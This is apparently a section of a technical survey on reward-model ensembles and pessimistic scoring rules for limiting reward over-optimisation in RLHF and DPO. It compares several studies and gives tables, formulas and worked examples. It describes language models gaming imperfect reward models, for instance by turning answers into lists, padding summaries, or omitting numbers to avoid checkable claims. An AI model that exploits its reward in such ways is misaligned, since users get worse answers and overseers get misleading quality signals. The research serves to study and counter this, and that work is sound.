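The best-of-$n$ experiments selected from up to 12,500 responses, which corresponds to a drift of about 8.4. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules ended with gold scores about 30% higher than the average single model's when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean rule, but not when it used either of the two pessimistic rules.

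A 75% improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the percentage depends on where the gold score has its zero. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensembles' choices higher than a single reward model's on the same prompts about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split.

With reinforcement learning and no drift penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small drift penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Disagreement between the members explains some of this difference. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently moved the language model towards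 responses that some members overrated.

The next table shows the percentage of prompts for which the gold model ranked the ensemble's result above a single reward model's when the labels were noisy.

| Reward model size | Best-of-$n$, mean | Best-of-$n$, variance penalty | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 | 50.8 | 59.0 |
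| 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 63.1 |

Most of the benefit came from averaging in best-of-$n$, but in reinforcement learning the variance penalty contributed at least as much as averaging. These figures vary by about three points depending on which single model is the opponent. Ensembles of five did about as well as ensembles of four, and changing the weight on the variance had little effect.

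Some sample answers show what the gold score can miss. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a language model trained on one reward model said several times that the airport was a major hub for a variety of airlines. With the variance penalty, the answer was less repetitive but placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, although it is a short drive south.

### Different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's explanation by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and fine-tuning each five times. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task and size, they could then build an ensemble from members with different pretraining, or from members with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds. They trained most of the reward models on real human preferences.

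All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. For the largest models, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its average score for its choice was 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave those choices an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble, which have the same pretraining, therefore share much of one another's overestimates.

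The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the selected response to one from the starting model. Each ensemble member has 3 billion parameters.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 78.8 |
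| Pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Pretraining seeds, lowest member | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Combining reward models with different pretraining roughly doubled the benefit of an ensemble on summaries and added less on dialogue. Pessimism did not help at this size, nor did it help in Afrin and Shihab's mathematics test, where no rule for combining scores clearly beat the mean. Pessimism had a slight advantage on summaries with the smallest models, which make more errors.

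Reinforcement learning moved the language models further from their starting points, and a smaller $\lambda$ allows more of this drift. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for dialogue, using the mean of each ensemble.

| Reward model size | $\lambda$ | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 220 million | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
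| 220 million | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 3 billion | 0.05 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.025 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

With small reward models, the pretraining ensemble delayed the fall in score as optimisation increased but did not prevent it. With large reward models, only the single model's score fell within the range tested.

These scores may be too favourable, because the larger reward model learned from the same preferences as the ensembles and may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a general language model, PaLM 2, as a judge. PaLM 2 also rated the results of ensembles above those of single models, but its ratings showed more over-optimisation during reinforcement learning.

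They then looked for specific habits that training had exaggerated, even with pretraining ensembles.

- In dialogue, about half of the answers became lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but none of the typical lengths in the data came close to those the trained model produced.
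- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

Language models trained on individual members developed similar habits to those trained on the whole ensemble, although the use of lists surged with only three of the five members. Because the members agreed in rewarding these features, measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

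### Why the two studies sound different

Coste and colleagues conclude that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling, and in reinforcement learning when combined with a small drift penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it. Both found that ensembles outperform single reward models. Their disagreement about how much over-optimisation remains probably has more to do with how they measured success than with the ensembles themselves.

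In Coste and colleagues' design, the gold model both supplies the labels and judges the result. If the gold model overrates lists, a language model that writes nothing but lists gets a high gold score and the problem goes undetected. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels, a differently trained judge, and direct counts of lists and copied text, so they could detect errors that a gold model would share with the reward models.

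The kind of label noise also matters. Randomly flipped labels have no consistent pattern, so members trained with different seeds can learn different errors from them, and averaging removes some of those errors. But human preferences contain regular patterns, such as a slight bias towards longer summaries, that every member can learn and extend too far.

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained close to convergence at each value of $\lambda$, whereas Coste and colleagues recorded gold scores during runs of fixed length. However, when Coste and colleagues extended one set of noisy-label runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the ensembles' gold scores stayed near their best, so more training alone did not expose the problem under a gold judge.

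### One formula for the pessimistic rules

The mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They replace the single reward with a distribution $p$ of possible rewards for each response. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The worst the adversary can do is

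$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big].$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, the penalty deters the adversary from making changes, and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean reward. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest possible reward. If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\lambda)$, where the second term is the variance penalty.

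Suppose five members score a response at 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.8, the figures used for sequence B earlier.

| $\lambda$ | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | −0.46 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the variance penalty gives a score far below that of any member. The exact formula never gives a score below the lowest member's, 0.2, so it cannot fully correct the score of an answer that all the members overrate.

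Hahami and colleagues propose using the drift penalty's $\lambda$ to set the variance weight too, so that the developer need not choose it separately. They acknowledge that the two values of $\lambda$ need not be equal, but reusing the same one seems risky. Coste and colleagues combined a drift penalty of 0.01 with a variance weight of 0.5, while the proposed rule would set that weight to $1/(2 \times 0.01) = 50$. With five members, the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71%, so a weight that large would make the score mostly noise wherever members disagree appreciably.

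The derivation also doesn't settle whether pessimism is right. The same paper gives a Bayesian argument that treats $e^{r/\lambda}$ as the probability that a response is optimal. For a normal distribution, the resulting score is $\mu + \sigma^2/2\lambda$, so uncertainty raises it. The pessimistic version comes from assuming an adversary, which is a reasonable way to model a search that exploits errors, but the size of the penalty then depends on how powerful the developer assumes the adversary to be.

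### Cheaper ensembles

Most developers cannot pretrain five language models, and five fine-tuned copies take five times the memory of one. Low-rank adapters reduce the memory needed by freezing the pretrained weights and training a small correction to each chosen weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a correction of rank 8 has about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on such ensembles has varied only the fine-tuning, so the members share the same pretraining.

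Other designs share even more of the network between members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives each member its own linear output layer on a shared network and uses the lowest of their scores. Sharing features makes the members less diverse, as with the bootstrapped heads described earlier. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that adapter ensembles still need extra memory and computation, and looks for an uncertainty estimate that a developer can add to a single trained reward model.

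Weight averaging combines several fine-tuned reward models into one by averaging their weights, so scoring a response takes no longer than with a single model. The averaged model returns only one score, so there is no disagreement from which to compute a variance penalty. Xue (2025), in *PIRA*, compared averaging the weights of three checkpoints from a training run with a kind of averaging that needs less compute. PIRA puts an instruction to judge the answer before each prompt, averages the scores over six such instructions, and applies dropout 12 times to the final scoring layers.

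Most of PIRA's improvement came from the instructions. For a model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy on one data set rose from 64.3% to 73.0% when Xue added an instruction, and to 75.5% with all the averaging. Across six data sets, PIRA averaged 69.8%, compared with 69.3% for weight averaging with the same kind of instruction. The 12 dropout passes added about 7% to the running time, but averaging over six instructions took six times as much computation. In a reinforcement learning test with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score rose and then fell with an ordinary reward model of 1.5 billion parameters, but kept rising with PIRA. PIRA's reward model was also more accurate, so averaging may not explain the difference.

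### Gaussian processes on text embeddings

The Bayesian last layer described earlier is a simple Gaussian process on text embeddings, with a kernel that is linear in the network's features. Hahami and colleagues favour it for reward models because it needs only one pass through the network and its normal posterior suits the variance penalty.

A linear kernel extrapolates trends beyond the data. Suppose one feature is length, and the comparisons imply that each extra unit adds 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An answer ten units longer gets an extra 5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A pessimistic score that subtracts a multiple of this standard deviation favours the longer answer as long as the multiple is below 10. The standard deviation is small relative to the gain because the data determine the slope well, even though they may contain no answers of that length.

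A Gaussian process with a distance-based kernel would avoid this, since its predictions return to the prior mean far from the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest Gaussian process methods for preferences for future work, because they represent how far a response is from the training data. Such a kernel needs embeddings in which distance reflects relevant differences, and general-purpose embeddings often failed at this for proteins. Exact computation also takes a lot of memory, since a kernel matrix for the 46,000 comparisons in Coste and colleagues' main data set would have about 2 billion entries. Neither group tested a Gaussian process, so there is no comparison on language data like those for continuous inputs and proteins.

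### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the solution given earlier, $\pi \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\lambda}$, to write the reward as $\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the language model's probabilities. The implied reward can still be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits how often GPT-4 prefers the trained model's answers as drift increases, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

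*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses a pessimistic ensemble in this setting. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains one low-rank adapter on each. Apart from a correction for each member's average score on the prompt, the final model gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any member gives it. If one member gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the lowest values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. After rescaling, the second answer, which neither member ranked first, has a probability of 60%.

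To sample from this combination, the developer can draw an answer from one member and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member assigns to that answer, divided by the probability assigned by the member it came from. If the answer is rejected, the developer draws again. This takes two attempts on average in the example, and more when the members agree less. A faster version combines the probabilities one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

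Training members on separate parts of the data makes them differ more than bootstrapping does, but each of the $L$ members learns from only $1/L$ of the comparisons. For finite sets of prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO does well if the data cover the responses a good model would give, whereas the usual guarantee for DPO requires the data to cover all responses. With 1,000 prompts, ten possible responses to each and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires 51 members, but the experiments worked best with two or three.

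In those experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. PEPO's win rate at its best epoch was 76.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The better of two other methods designed to counter over-optimisation reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Using more ensemble members than necessary made the two 7-billion-parameter models worse, as the theory predicts.

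The ensemble may not account for all of PEPO's stability. With three members, each trains on a third of the data per epoch, so if the batch size is the same, each takes a third as many steps. Some of the over-optimisation might therefore only be delayed.

### Larger models and stronger optimisation

Ensembles still help as models grow, within the range researchers have tested. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-$n$ tests, ensembles outperformed single models by a larger margin with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters than with smaller ones. Eisenstein and colleagues still found an advantage at 3 billion. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO also performs well with a 34-billion-parameter language model. These are small models by the standards of 2026, and the tests with separately pretrained members stop at 3 billion parameters.

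In larger models, fine-tuning seeds may produce more useful disagreement, which would reduce the disadvantage of sharing one pretrained model. In the best-of-$n$ tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, a reward model scored its own choices higher than models with different pretraining did. Models with the same pretraining also scored those choices lower, but only by part of this gap. For summaries, that part rose from 27% of the gap at 220 million parameters to 47% at 3 billion, and for dialogue it rose from 36% to 59%. Even the whole gap is smaller than the true overestimate, because the models with different pretraining learned from the same preferences.

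Stronger optimisation causes more problems for ensembles than increasing model size does. With 220-million-parameter reward models, even ensembles with separately pretrained members only delayed the fall in dialogue scores. Habits that all members rewarded, such as writing longer summaries, became stronger during training. To catch these habits, a developer needs new human judgements of the trained model's outputs, which turns the frozen setting back into a closed loop.
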